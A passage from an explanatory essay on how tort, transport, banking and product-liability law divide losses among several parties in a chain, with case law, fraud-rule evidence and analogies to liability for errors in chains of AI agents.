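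The organiser had argued that if a jury could assign percentages, each defendant should owe only its own percentage. Tobriner replied that a percentage compares how blameworthy the parties were and doesn't divide the injury into separate pieces. Someone with 10% of the fault may have been a necessary cause of the entire injury. The same is true in a chain of agents if correcting any one error would have prevented the loss.

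Insolvency makes this arrangement more controversial. Suppose an injury costs $100,000, and the victim is 20% at fault, a solvent company 30% and a bankrupt company 50%. Under Tobriner's rule, the solvent company owes $80,000. Zavos argues that everyone still able to bear the loss, including a careless victim, should share the bankrupt party's portion in proportion to their fault. The solvent company would pay $60,000 and the victim would bear $40,000. If the victim was not at fault, the solvent company pays the full amount under both approaches, so it has a good reason to check whether its partners can pay.

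### When nobody knows who caused the harm

Shares of blame are harder to set when nobody can tell which careless party caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (Carter, 1948), Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. Both men carelessly fired at a bird that flew between them and Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet could have come from only one gun, but nobody could prove which.

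If Summers had needed to identify that gun, both men might have escaped liability. Carter held that each man had to prove he did not cause the injury. Since neither could, both were liable for the whole loss. Carter argued that defendants usually have much better access to evidence about the cause, but these two probably could not identify the pellet either, since they used the same gauge of shotgun and the same size of shot. The rule mainly placed the loss from this uncertainty on two careless men rather than an innocent one.

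Companies that run AI agents in a chain can decide in advance what evidence to keep, so placing the burden of proof on them may do more good than placing it on the hunters did.

However, *Summers* would not cover every chain with a missing log. The court had already found both hunters careless, and only the cause was uncertain. FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* explains that the victim must also show that no third person could have caused the injury. This is hard to show if the error might have come from a website, a tool or the user's instructions.

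Another California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), went further. A patient was injured while unconscious during an operation and couldn't say who had caused the injury. The court let him sue everyone connected with the operation and required them to explain what had happened. A customer harmed by a chain of opaque agents is in much the same position. But because the patient didn't first have to prove that any particular defendant was careless, applying *Ybarra* to agents could force a careful operator with poor records to pay for somebody else's error.

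### Doctrines that disagree about earlier and later wrongs

Abraham and White argue that courts developed these doctrines separately and never made them consistent. Suppose a company drops a package that breaks a passer-by's wrist, causing $10,000 of harm, and poor care afterwards adds $6,000. If a clinic treated the wrist negligently, the company is normally liable for the full $16,000, because an original wrongdoer is responsible for foreseeable aggravation of the injury. If the passer-by carelessly ignored the doctor's advice, most states limit the company's liability to $10,000. A court that applied comparative fault to the extra harm and blamed the company and the passer-by equally would award $13,000.

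The rule against recovering avoidable losses is almost the reverse of last clear chance, since the victim is the one who missed the last opportunity to limit the harm. Courts have abolished last clear chance but kept the rule on avoidable losses, apparently without noticing the conflict. The American Law Institute did notice it, but in 2022 its members voted 36 to 33 against bringing avoidable losses under comparative fault in its new restatement of remedies.

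States differ on how failing to wear a seat belt affects an injured person's compensation. Some don't allow evidence that the person wasn't wearing one. Others deny compensation for the injuries that a belt would have prevented, and others reduce the person's compensation by their share of fault.

Abraham and White reject foreseeability, blame, the need for a solvent defendant and ease of administration as explanations for these differences. Their criticism is convincing when the victim was careless, but the doctrines are more consistent than the article's title suggests when an innocent outsider sues two careless parties. A party that makes another's negligence more likely is generally liable along with the other. So is a party that injures someone who then suffers further harm from careless treatment. If the package injures a careful passer-by because two operators were negligent, the passer-by's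 claim normally won't depend on which operator's agent acted last.

### Incentives and the limits of decided cases

Decided cases can show how a rule works in practice and what behaviour it could reward. The trouble courts had distinguishing "active" from "passive" negligence shows that even experienced judges may be unable to apply a vague test consistently. The contractor cases show how a client could lower its risk of liability by giving up control, but not how many clients did so.

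The cases are also an unusual sample of accidents. A lawsuit normally begins after an injury, so the record leaves out accidents that somebody's care prevented. Justice Clark, dissenting in *American Motorcycle Assn v. Superior Court*, pointed out that the overwhelming majority of accident cases settled in whole or in part. He expected at least one party to be unable to pay in many of the others, so he thought courts would rarely divide the loss as the majority intended under its new rule. The rule a court would apply still affects settlements, but their terms are often private.

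A doctrine's survival is also weak evidence that it prevents accidents. Abraham and White explain that lawyers appeal to change the result of one case and prefer to argue that the trial judge misapplied existing law. Appeal courts usually consider only the issues that the parties raise, so they have few chances to compare doctrines. Judges do discuss deterrence, as in the Ford case, but they seldom have data on it. Nobody knows whether *Davies v. Mann* led wagon drivers to slow down or donkey owners to take less care.

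## How supply-chain law assigns losses

Tort courts usually try to work out what each party did. This is often impossible with freight, cheques and manufactured goods. A crate, for example, can cross three railroads before anyone opens it. The law in these trades therefore relies much more openly on each party's position in the chain. It often gives the victim one obvious party to collect from and lets that party pass the loss along the chain afterwards.

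### The last carrier must explain

In the 1890s, Annie Moore's luggage travelled from Charleston, Tennessee, to Boston over six connecting railroads and arrived damaged. She couldn't show where the damage had happened, so she sued the last railroad, relying on a presumption that goods that set out in good condition and arrive damaged were damaged in the last carrier's hands. In *Moore v. New York, New Haven, & Hartford Railroad*, Justice Holmes gave two reasons for the presumption. The first is that goods are assumed to stay in good condition until somebody shows otherwise, which normally happens only at delivery. This reason is weak, because finding the damage in Boston doesn't make the sixth railroad more likely than the third to have caused it. The second reason is practical. Massachusetts, like many other states, did not hold the first carrier responsible for the whole journey, so without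 the presumption Moore might have had no remedy. The last railroad could also find out what had happened far more easily than she could.

The last carrier can rebut the presumption. In an Arkansas case about damaged seed, the last carrier had caused an unnecessary delay, but the evidence allowed the jury to find that the damage happened earlier. An Illinois court, in an opinion on case.law, justified the presumption partly because the last carrier can protect itself by inspecting the goods when it receives them. A South Carolina court, in an opinion on vLex, added that railroads "receipt to one another" and can easily trace a loss.

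These inspections can assign most of the loss to the carriers that caused it. Suppose three carriers each do $100 of damage a month, an inspection at each handoff catches 80% of any earlier damage, and a carrier that notes damage on receipt can bill the previous carrier for it. The first carrier then pays $80, the second $96 and the last $124. Without inspections, the last carrier would pay all $300. With them, it still pays more than its share, but the first carrier has a good reason to handle goods carefully.

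The same arrangement would help less in the payment example. Inspecting a broken crate doesn't repair it, so an early carrier can't rely on a later one to prevent the loss. The payment agent's late check does prevent the loss, so there is nothing to charge back to an earlier agent.

South Carolina went further for shipments within the state, passing a statute that made the delivering carrier liable even if another carrier had caused the loss. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Under such a rule, a delivering carrier that finds damage on receipt must still pay the owner, so inspecting the goods helps the carrier only if it can refuse them or recover from someone else.

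### The Carmack Amendment

Where the presumption could be rebutted, the owner had to start again with an earlier carrier if the last one proved that the goods were already damaged when it received them. Railroads made recovery harder through their bills of lading, which serve as both receipt and contract for a shipment. In *Atlantic Coast Line v. Riverside Mills* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court described how these typically made each railroad liable only for its own part of the route. A shipper could lose against the first railroad because the goods had safely reached the second, and then lose against the second because they had reached the third. Shippers couldn't see the railroads' records, and many had to accept whatever settlement the railroads proposed.

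Congress responded in 1906 with the Carmack Amendment, which made the first carrier liable for losses anywhere on the journey, whatever its contract said. The first carrier could then recover from the carrier on whose line the loss had occurred. Congressman William Richardson expected recovery to be easy, because a railroad that refused to pay would lose the cooperation of the others. When the Supreme Court upheld the law, it observed that connecting railroads settled accounts with each other frequently and could locate a loss better than any shipper, but it conceded that recovery might sometimes fail.

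The amendment left in place the presumption against the last carrier. In November 1914, two carloads of apples left New York State in good condition and reached Nebraska frozen, and nobody could show where they froze. The last railroad argued that shippers no longer needed the presumption because they could now sue the first railroad. Justice McReynolds, writing for the Supreme Court in 1922, held that Congress meant shippers to have both the presumption and the right to sue the first railroad.

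A first carrier could be liable even for the failures of a company it had not chosen. In a 1913 case, a shipper sent tobacco from Virginia to Texas partly by sea. The railroad would have used an all-rail route, and had no joint route or rate with the steamship line. Holmes, by then on the U.S. Supreme Court, held the railroad liable despite evidence that the damage happened after the railroad had handed over the tobacco. The ruling protected the shipper, but Richardson's reason for expecting easy reimbursement hardly applied, since the railroad and the steamship line had no such partnership to lose.

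As it now stands in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the amendment lets the owner claim from the receiving or delivering carrier, or sue the carrier that allegedly caused the loss. If the receiving or delivering carrier pays, it can recover that amount and its reasonable defence costs from the carrier on whose line the loss occurred. A freight forwarder, which takes on a shipment and uses other companies to move it, counts as both the receiving and the delivering carrier. An orchestrator's operator is in a similar position, so this is probably the closest American transport law comes to a rule for orchestrators. But the forwarder can pass the loss on if it can show whose line the loss occurred on.

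That test depends on where the loss occurred, which may not be where the mistake occurred. Suppose the first carrier sets a refrigerated container to the wrong temperature and the fruit spoils on the second carrier's line. Read literally, the statute gives the first carrier a claim against the second. This may seldom matter for freight, because whoever holds the goods usually controls the risk. But in a chain of AI agents, one company's agent often makes the error and another company's agent carries it out. A recourse rule copied from the Carmack Amendment could therefore make the wrong operator pay.

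### Successive carriers by air

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs international air freight (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air*, 2004). If several airlines carry cargo in turn and the parties regard the journey as a single operation, the sender can claim from the first airline and the recipient from the last. Either can also claim from the airline that had the cargo when the damage occurred. These airlines are jointly and severally liable without proof of carelessness, and they can't contract out of that liability.

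An injured passenger has fewer choices than a cargo owner, and can normally claim only from the airline that operated the flight on which the accident happened. The difference is sensible, because a passenger knows which flight that was, while the owner of a crate usually doesn't know which flight it was damaged on.

To compare the rules, suppose carriers A, B and C move a crate that weighs 50 kilograms and is worth $9,000, and it arrives broken. For the Montreal Convention, assume that all three are airlines on an international route. The convention originally limited liability for cargo to 17 Special Drawing Rights per kilogram, a unit that the International Monetary Fund defines from a basket of currencies. The limit for the crate would be 850 units, or somewhat more than $1,000, unless the sender declared a higher value and paid any extra charge. Inflation reviews can raise the limit.

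| Rule | Whom the owner can claim from | If records show that B broke the crate | If nobody knows who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-carrier presumption | C, unless C rebuts the presumption | C owes nothing and the owner must pursue B | C pays $9,000 |
| Carmack Amendment | A or C, or B if it caused the damage | A or C pays $9,000 and recovers it from B, with defence costs | A or C pays $9,000 and probably can't recover it |
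| Montreal Convention | The sender from A, the recipient from C, either from B if it had the crate at the time | Any of these airlines pays up to the limit; other law governs recourse | A or C pays up to the limit; other law governs recourse |

The Carmack statute lets the shipper and the carrier agree in writing on a lower value, and the Carmack figures assume they did not. Under the Montreal Convention, the recipient must also complain in writing within 14 days of receiving damaged cargo. That deadline is reasonable for a broken crate but would be harsh for an agent's error, which might stay hidden in a company's accounts for months.

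### Forged and altered cheques

For each type of cheque fraud, the law sets who bears the loss by default. Courts mainly look at which type occurred when they choose between the paying bank, which holds the account of the person who wrote the cheque, and the depositary bank, which took the cheque from the depositor.

The rule for a forged account holder's signature comes from *Price v. Neal*, an English case of 1762. According to Pfotenhauer, John Price had agreed to pay drafts (written orders for payment) that Benjamin Sutton drew on him. Price paid one draft and accepted another, but both were forged. He sued Edward Neal, who had acquired them, to get his money back. According to a lawyer's argument in *National Park Bank v. Ninth National Bank* (Cetient), Price lost because Lord Mansfield thought all the negligence was on Price's side, since it was his job to know Sutton's handwriting.

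American law applies the same reasoning to banks. The Federal Reserve Board's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (2018) explains that the paying bank bears the loss when someone forges an account holder's signature, because it is supposedly best placed to recognise that signature. The bank that presents the cheque promises only that it doesn't know of any such forgery.

The rule is different for a forged endorsement. An endorsement is the signature with which the payee passes a cheque on, and someone who steals the cheque may forge it. Under New York's commercial code, as published by the New York State Senate, a bank that passes on a cheque for payment warrants that it has good title or acts for someone who does. A forged endorsement breaks that warranty, so the paying bank can recover from the bank that presented the cheque. Each bank can then recover from the one before it,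 back to the depositary bank, which can recover only from its customer, who may have disappeared.

Each loss falls roughly on the bank that can most easily detect the forgery. The paying bank has a sample of its customer's signature, which the depositary bank usually lacks. The paying bank has no reason to know the payee's signature, but the depositary bank deals with the depositor and can ask for identification. Even for the better-placed bank, detection may be hard. By early 2017, the Federal Reserve Banks were receiving over 99.99% of cheques electronically, and a bank that processes images in bulk is unlikely to compare many signatures by eye.

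When a thief forges both the account holder's signature and an endorsement, the forged account holder's signature determines the outcome and a bank's alleged failure to inspect the endorsements is immaterial, according to a note on *Winkie, Inc. v. Heritage Bank* (1981) in the Wisconsin State Legislature's annotated statutes. The paying bank can therefore bear the loss even if the depositary bank could easily have caught the thief. However, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2008) describes a framework that combines these forgery categories with comparative negligence.

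### When the original cheque is gone

If somebody alters a genuine cheque, such as by changing the payee's name, the depositary bank usually bears the loss. Modern copying has made this rule hard to apply, as *Wachovia Bank, N.A. v. Foster Bancshares, Inc., and Foster Bank* (FindLaw) shows. A woman named Choi deposited a company's $133,026 cheque at Foster Bank with her own name in place of the payee's, then withdrew the money and vanished. Wachovia, the paying bank, had destroyed the paper cheque, as was its normal practice, so nobody could tell whether Choi had altered the original or printed a perfect forgery. Foster would bear the loss if the cheque was altered, and Wachovia would bear it if the cheque was forged.

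Judge Richard Posner could not settle the case by looking for the cheapest cost avoider. Foster, the bank that took the deposit, would have seen no marks of alteration on a forged copy of the check, but the unusual size of the deposit might have made it suspicious. Posner presumed that the check had been altered, since changing a payee's name is "the classic alteration", and Foster lost. Another federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about such cases in the same year.

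The Federal Reserve Board resolved the conflict with a rule that took effect in 2019. If two banks disagree about whether a fraudulent cheque was altered or forged, and the original is unavailable, a court presumes it was altered. The depositary bank can rebut this by showing that the cheque was probably not altered, and the presumption ends if everyone in the dispute can examine the original. It also doesn't apply between two banks if one sent the other the paper cheque. Wachovia received the paper cheque from Foster, so it could not have used the presumption.

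The exception keeps paying banks from destroying a suspicious original cheque and then benefiting from its absence. The depositary bank or an intermediary bank now usually converts the cheque to an image before it reaches the paying bank, so the presumption tends to burden the side that had the paper.

### Sellers and makers of components

In the United States, a business that sells a defective product can generally be held strictly liable for injuries the product causes, even if the business only bought it from a wholesaler and resold it. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a car dealer. The court reasoned that a dealer can press the manufacturer for safer cars, and that the two can adjust the cost between them over their continuing business relationship.

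A seller that did nothing wrong can usually claim indemnity from its supplier, which can claim from its own supplier. If a defective heater injures a customer and the shop pays $30,000, the manufacturer should eventually bear that loss. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the loss stays with the company that can't pass it on. Many states now protect sellers that had no part in the defect, often only if the victim can collect from the manufacturer.

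Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound component isn't liable merely because its customer built it into a dangerous product. The American Law Institute's restatement of products liability (1998) holds the supplier liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. For instance, a pump maker normally wouldn't be liable if a customer put a good pump into a badly designed machine, but it might be if its own engineers had helped design the machine.

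The doctrine spares a supplier from having to investigate every customer's design. The operator of a general translation agent could hardly inspect every chain that uses it, so the doctrine has some appeal for agents too. But it makes helping a customer riskier than staying away. A supplier that notices a dangerous design may prefer not to get involved, even though its advice might be the cheapest way to prevent an injury.

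### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies strict liability to software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or brands it as their own. Developing a product for one's own use also counts, but only running another company's product does not. In the cake example, the passer-by could claim from the drone's maker if the drone was defective. Drone Delivery would be liable under the directive only if it also counted as a manufacturer or had another role the directive covers, such as importer.

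If a defective component causes the harm, its manufacturer and the company that built it into the product are jointly and severally liable. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from a company that handles storage and dispatch. A distributor is liable only if it fails to identify one of these companies promptly. This liability is much narrower than that of American sellers, but it gives distributors a reason to know who supplies them.

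The directive also lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software component agree by contract not to seek recourse from that company if the component proves defective. This is meant to support innovation, and the victim can still sue the small company directly. But the waiver gives the company less reason to test its software and shifts more of that work to the manufacturer.

Victims must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but courts will presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the product obviously malfunctions or breaches a mandatory safety requirement. Some laws require products to be able to keep logs, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and lacking that ability counts as a breach. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective,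 or that the defect likely caused the damage.

That may not help when the defect could be in any of several agents. Suppose a run involved three agents from different manufacturers, each equally likely to contain the only defect. None is more likely than not to be defective, so a court that read "likely" as "more likely than not" would presume nothing. Under the last-carrier presumption, the victim would at least have a defendant.

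A victim may do better by arguing that the other agents are components of the orchestrator. Whether this argument succeeds depends on whether the orchestrator's manufacturer controlled the connection, by making it or by authorising or consenting to it. Under the directive, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. But if a television maker presents its product as including a video app, it is liable for defects in the app, even if the user has to download it from another company. An orchestrator that looks up an agent in a public directory falls between these examples, because its manufacturer did not approve that particular agent but its software made the connection.

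If courts treat third-party agents that connect to an open system as outside the manufacturer's control, a company that carefully selects a few partners and presents them as part of its product could face more liability than one that lets any agent connect. The open system's manufacturer would still have to design for the foreseeable effects of other products on its own product, which narrows the gap somewhat.

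The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for personal injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. It therefore doesn't cover a lost payment.

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so no victim can use it yet in early December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't sue a private company under the directive alone and must rely on existing national law. Agents already on the market remain under the old rules until a substantial modification makes them new products. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can be such a modification.

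### Agents chosen at run time

The feature of these systems that would transfer most easily to AI agents is a fixed party to claim against. The tobacco case shows that a law can make the first company liable for the whole chain even if that company had no joint arrangement with the next one. For agents, the first company is also the most practical choice, because the customer knows who accepted the task but may not know which agent acted last or how many took part.

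Recourse is harder to copy because it depended on relationships that agents' operators may lack. Railroads traded with each other constantly and could deduct a claim from the next settlement. A remote agent's operator might be insolvent or impossible to identify, and the orchestrator's operator would then keep the loss even if it had good evidence. The Montreal Convention provides a model for a partial remedy, since it requires states to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. A directory of agents could require the same of every operator it lists.

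Cheque warranties may be a better model for companies that have never dealt with each other, because a bank gives them by law when it passes on a cheque. A statute or the terms of a protocol could attach similar warranties to handoffs between agents. An operator might warrant, for example, that the user authorised a payment and that its agent did not change the amount. This could work well for payments, where messages have a standard form and possible errors are fairly easy to list. It would be much harder for an agent that hands over a market analysis, because nobody has agreed which mistakes the sender should prevent and which the recipient should catch. The argument that agents are not fixed components raises a similar difficulty for product law.

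Receipts would also be weaker evidence than they are for freight, because a carrier can see that apples are frozen, while an agent may not be able to tell a wrong account number from a right one. If inspections in the earlier freight example caught only 10% of existing damage instead of 80%, the last carrier would pay $271 of the $300, and the presumption would have almost the same effect as a rule that always holds the last actor liable. To catch more errors, each operator would need enough of the earlier record to check what its agent receives, and companies may be reluctant to share that with the agent of a company they don't know.

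## What happened when allocation rules changed

A change in the law can show how a liability rule affects behaviour if little else changes at the same time. The closest precedents for a chain of AI agents come from American states that limited joint and several liability, card networks that made some shops pay for counterfeit fraud, and a British rule that made banks share the cost of scams.

### American states limit joint and several liability

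In the 1980s and 1990s, many American states reformed their tort law, often by limiting joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole loss from a defendant who was only partly at fault. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental death rates fell in states that limited the rule, relative to other states. One might expect the reform to cause more accidents, because it reduces what defendants together pay when one of them is bankrupt.

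Their explanation is that some parties had been relying on a richer defendant to pay. Suppose a doctor and a hospital carelessly cause a $900,000 injury, and the doctor is 60% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from the hospital. The hospital could claim $540,000 from the doctor, but it may not bother if the doctor has little money or insurance. Under several liability, the hospital owes only $360,000 and the victim has to pursue the doctor for the rest, so a doctor who used to expect to pay nothing now has a reason to be careful.

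This only works if recourse was failing before the reform. If the hospital always recovered its $540,000, the doctor would bear the same amount under both rules. The reform also cuts the hospital's exposure, so the hospital has less reason to supervise. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm*, looked for the same effect in childbirth, using the records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. Complications of labour and caesarean sections became less common after states limited joint and several liability, but more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering. This contrast is the best evidence for the mechanism, because a cap reduces what a careless doctor can owe, while limiting joint and several liability may increase it. If births had simply been getting safer when states changed their laws, both reforms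 should have appeared to help.

Other studies of medical care have produced conflicting results. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of American hospital discharges from 1994 to 2007, which found that limiting joint and several liability reduced preventable complications. But Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry*, found no association between adverse birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the price of malpractice insurance. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may already push obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile, in which case changing liability would hardly affect patients.

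*State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment*, a study of older patients with shoulder injuries, suggests the opposite. It reports that surgery for torn shoulder tendons was 5 percentage points more common in states whose rules on joint and several liability it classes as lowering doctors' liability. This is weaker evidence because the study compares states with each other rather than before and after a reform. Currie and MacLeod argue that limiting joint and several liability raises doctors' liability, so researchers evidently disagree even on whether this reform raises or lowers it.

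The main weakness of all the before-and-after studies is that legislatures chose when to change the rules and often passed several reforms together. The result on accidental deaths needs extra caution because many fatal accidents don't involve two defendants, let alone one rich and one poor. Still, the mechanism fits a chain of agents well. If customers can always collect from a large company that runs the orchestrator, and that company rarely tries to recover the money from the small operators it uses, those operators have little reason to test their agents.

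### Card networks charge the side without the chip

Until October 2015, the bank that issued an American payment card generally bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then changed their rules to promote EMV, the standard for chip cards. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) reported that liability would shift to whichever party still relied on the magnetic stripe. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it, the shop paid. If both or neither had adopted the chip, the bank still paid.

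This is close to the conditional rule in the payment example, under which the last actor is liable only if the first party took care. It also avoids that rule's main practical difficulty. Nobody has to judge whether the shop was careful in general, because both sides can tell whether a card has a chip and whether a terminal can read it.

Payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose rapidly, from less than 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards, according to a February 2025 briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The card networks had announced the change three or four years ahead, so issuers and shops had time to prepare.

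The effect on fraud was much less impressive. The briefing uses the central bank's surveys of large debit card issuers. It separates networks that traditionally asked for a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard, from those that asked for a PIN. The table gives fraud in cents per $100 of in-person payments.

| Type of fraud | Network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | Signature | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
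| Counterfeit card | PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| All in-person fraud | Signature | – | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| All in-person fraud | PIN | – | 6.5 | 3.7 |

Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks returned to its old level within six years. In Australia and France, which had adopted chips earlier, it was around 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. One likely reason for the return is that criminals copied magnetic stripes onto cards with deliberately damaged chips, which made terminals fall back to reading the stripe. Issuers generally bear the loss on these fallback payments, so a shop with a chip terminal has little financial reason to refuse them.

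Early figures had looked far better. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016) reported a 54% fall in counterfeit fraud costs between April 2015 and April 2016. That figure covered only retailers that had finished or nearly finished installing chip terminals, and criminals had a strong incentive to move to those that hadn't. Leaving out the losses of retailers that haven't complied can make a rule like this look more successful than it is.

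Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) used data from payment processors to show that merchants bore a significantly higher share of losses soon after the change, and expected the increase to fade as more shops adopted chips. It did fade on the PIN networks, but on the signature networks merchants were losing 7.9 cents per $100 in 2021, compared with 4.3 cents for issuers. Petrol stations were exempt until October 2020, and the end of that exemption may explain part of the later rise.

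Cardholders' losses also increased, to 2.5 cents per $100 on the signature networks in 2021, although neither the law nor the networks' rules had changed for cardholders. The cause is unknown, but the Kansas City Fed's briefing suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds or cardholders slower to report fraud. If issuers did become stricter, customers bore some of the loss that the rule was supposed to divide between banks and shops.

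### Did the fraud move online?

Chips don't protect online purchases, so many people expected criminals to move online. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* assumed that chips had pushed fraud into online and telephone sales. Fraud had shifted that way in many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s.

The American data don't show such a surge. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the rate of remote fraud on the signature networks' debit cards rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the change could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. On the PIN networks, the rate rose by more than 6 cents before the change and by less than 3 cents after it.

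Hayashi offers two explanations. Criminals could still make money in shops, so they had less reason to leave. American companies had also installed fairly advanced tools against online fraud by 2015, while countries that switched a decade earlier had not.

The trade press had some basis for its claim, though. Remote purchases on the signature networks' debit cards grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. Even at a constant fraud rate, the amount stolen would have grown fivefold. A bank that saw online fraud making up more of its losses could easily have blamed the chip for an increase that came from people shopping online more.

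Merchants generally bear the loss from online fraud, but the loss shifts to the card issuer if the merchant used 3D Secure, a system that asks the cardholder for something like a one-time password. Europe and Australia have adopted 3D Secure widely but the United States has not, so offering to shift the loss doesn't guarantee that merchants will adopt the safeguard. Perhaps American merchants decided that the protection wasn't worth the sales they might lose by adding a step at checkout.

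None of these figures has a proper comparison group. The rule applied to almost the whole country at once, and other countries differ in too many ways, including their use of PINs. The figures also cover only debit cards and stop in 2021. They are much better evidence that the rule sped up adoption than of how much fraud it prevented.

### Britain makes the receiving firm pay half

Britain's equal split for bank-transfer scams, officially called authorised push payment (APP) scams, is the nearest thing to an experiment with fixed shares. Before October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code under which the sending firm refunded victims unless an exception applied, for example because they had ignored warnings. Firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. The regulator commissioned an evaluation of the new rule, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam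 Policies* (2026), which treats this difference as the key to what should happen next. For a loss of £100 that a victim gets back in full, the firms' positions changed as follows:

| Firm | Usual cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm that followed the code | £100 | £50 |
| Sending firm outside the code | Little or nothing | £50 |
| Receiving firm | Little or nothing | £50 |

As the first row shows, banks that had been refunding victims voluntarily now pay half as much for each refund, so the split weakened their reason to stop outgoing scams, much as the models of teams predict. The reduction is smaller in practice because these banks had been refunding only 49% to 85% of the value of their customers' losses.

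Receiving firms changed their controls. Criminals collect stolen money through "mule" accounts, which belong to people they have recruited or deceived, and the receiving firm opens and monitors these accounts. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had built new systems to monitor incoming payments, checked new customers more strictly and frozen suspicious money faster. One large bank that had followed the voluntary code said its plans for outgoing payments were already in place before the rule, but that the 50:50 split helped it justify spending on incoming ones. Without the split, the bank said, it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at the same time as another large project.

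A firm outside the code said it had expected its losses to rise from a small sum to £15 million or £20 million a year, so its chief executive led a review of its controls. The firm built new detection models and a way to hold suspicious payments, and its losses were about 50% below the forecast. Companies have some reason to tell a regulator's evaluator that they responded well, though this one openly said that money was its main motive.

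The fraud figures support the same conclusion. Before the rule, the firms with the highest rates of incoming scams received 25 to 40 times as much stolen money, relative to their payments, as the firms with the lowest rates. The five worst firms then cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while rates at the five best changed by no more than 23%, and some didn't fall at all.

Some of that pattern would have appeared without any rule. A firm with an exceptionally bad nine months will usually do better afterwards, and a firm with weak controls can improve more cheaply than one with strong controls. But luck is a poor explanation for cuts of this size at all five of the worst firms. The cuts and the interviews together make it likely that paying half the loss changed what receiving firms did.

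The equal split also avoided the problem in the payment example, because the banks' checks are far from perfect. One large bank said that after years of investment, it detected 53% of the value of attempted scams in 2025.

### How far scams fell

Frontier Economics estimated the overall effect with a regression on monthly losses from scams over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. It compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023 and adjusted for a summer peak. It left out January to September 2024 because firms already knew the final rule and were preparing for it. Losses fell by an estimated £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices of dates and seasonal adjustments gave estimated reductions of £5.5 million to £7.2 million a month.

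The rule covered every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and says it could not isolate the rule's effect. Other fraud protections changed around the same time. A new law gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments from 30 October 2024, three weeks after the reimbursement rule began, and a service that checks the recipient's name had recently expanded to cover around 99% of Faster Payments. Losses were also falling before the rule took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports a fall of 18% between the first halves of 2023 and 2024. That fall could reflect firms preparing early for the rule, as Frontier Economics assumes, or a decline that had already begun.

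Late reporting may also make the last few months before September 2025 look better than they were, because victims may take months to realise that someone has cheated them. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when it happened and counted only those that victims reported within six months. Firms supplied their data between December 2025 and February 2026, so a firm that answered in December could have had six full months of reports only for scams up to June.

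The same data show losses about 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023 when losses are dated by when victims claimed, although the last three months are extrapolated. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, also reports a rise. Late claims for old investment scams explain part of the difference. More victims may also have come forward, although only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. The direction of the headline result is plausible, but the 21% figure is less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

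Some scams probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses from scam payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, an increase more than half the size of the estimated fall in domestic losses. The increase and the fall were dated differently, and nobody can say how much of the increase came from scams that moved. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million, but most of that growth came before the rule took effect in October 2024.

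Frontier Economics estimates that the rule also cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention, claims and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million in avoided scams leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. That gain could disappear if a third or more of the avoided scams had moved elsewhere or would have stopped without the rule.

The share of victims' losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The regulator's figure is higher because it covers only claims that firms judged eligible for at least some refund. Firms had returned 88% of the money lost in those claims, or £316 million, by the end of March 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR publishes Q1 2026 APP scams reimbursement dashboard*. They paid £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter. Firms rejected about 2% of claims in that quarter because the customer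 had not been careful enough.

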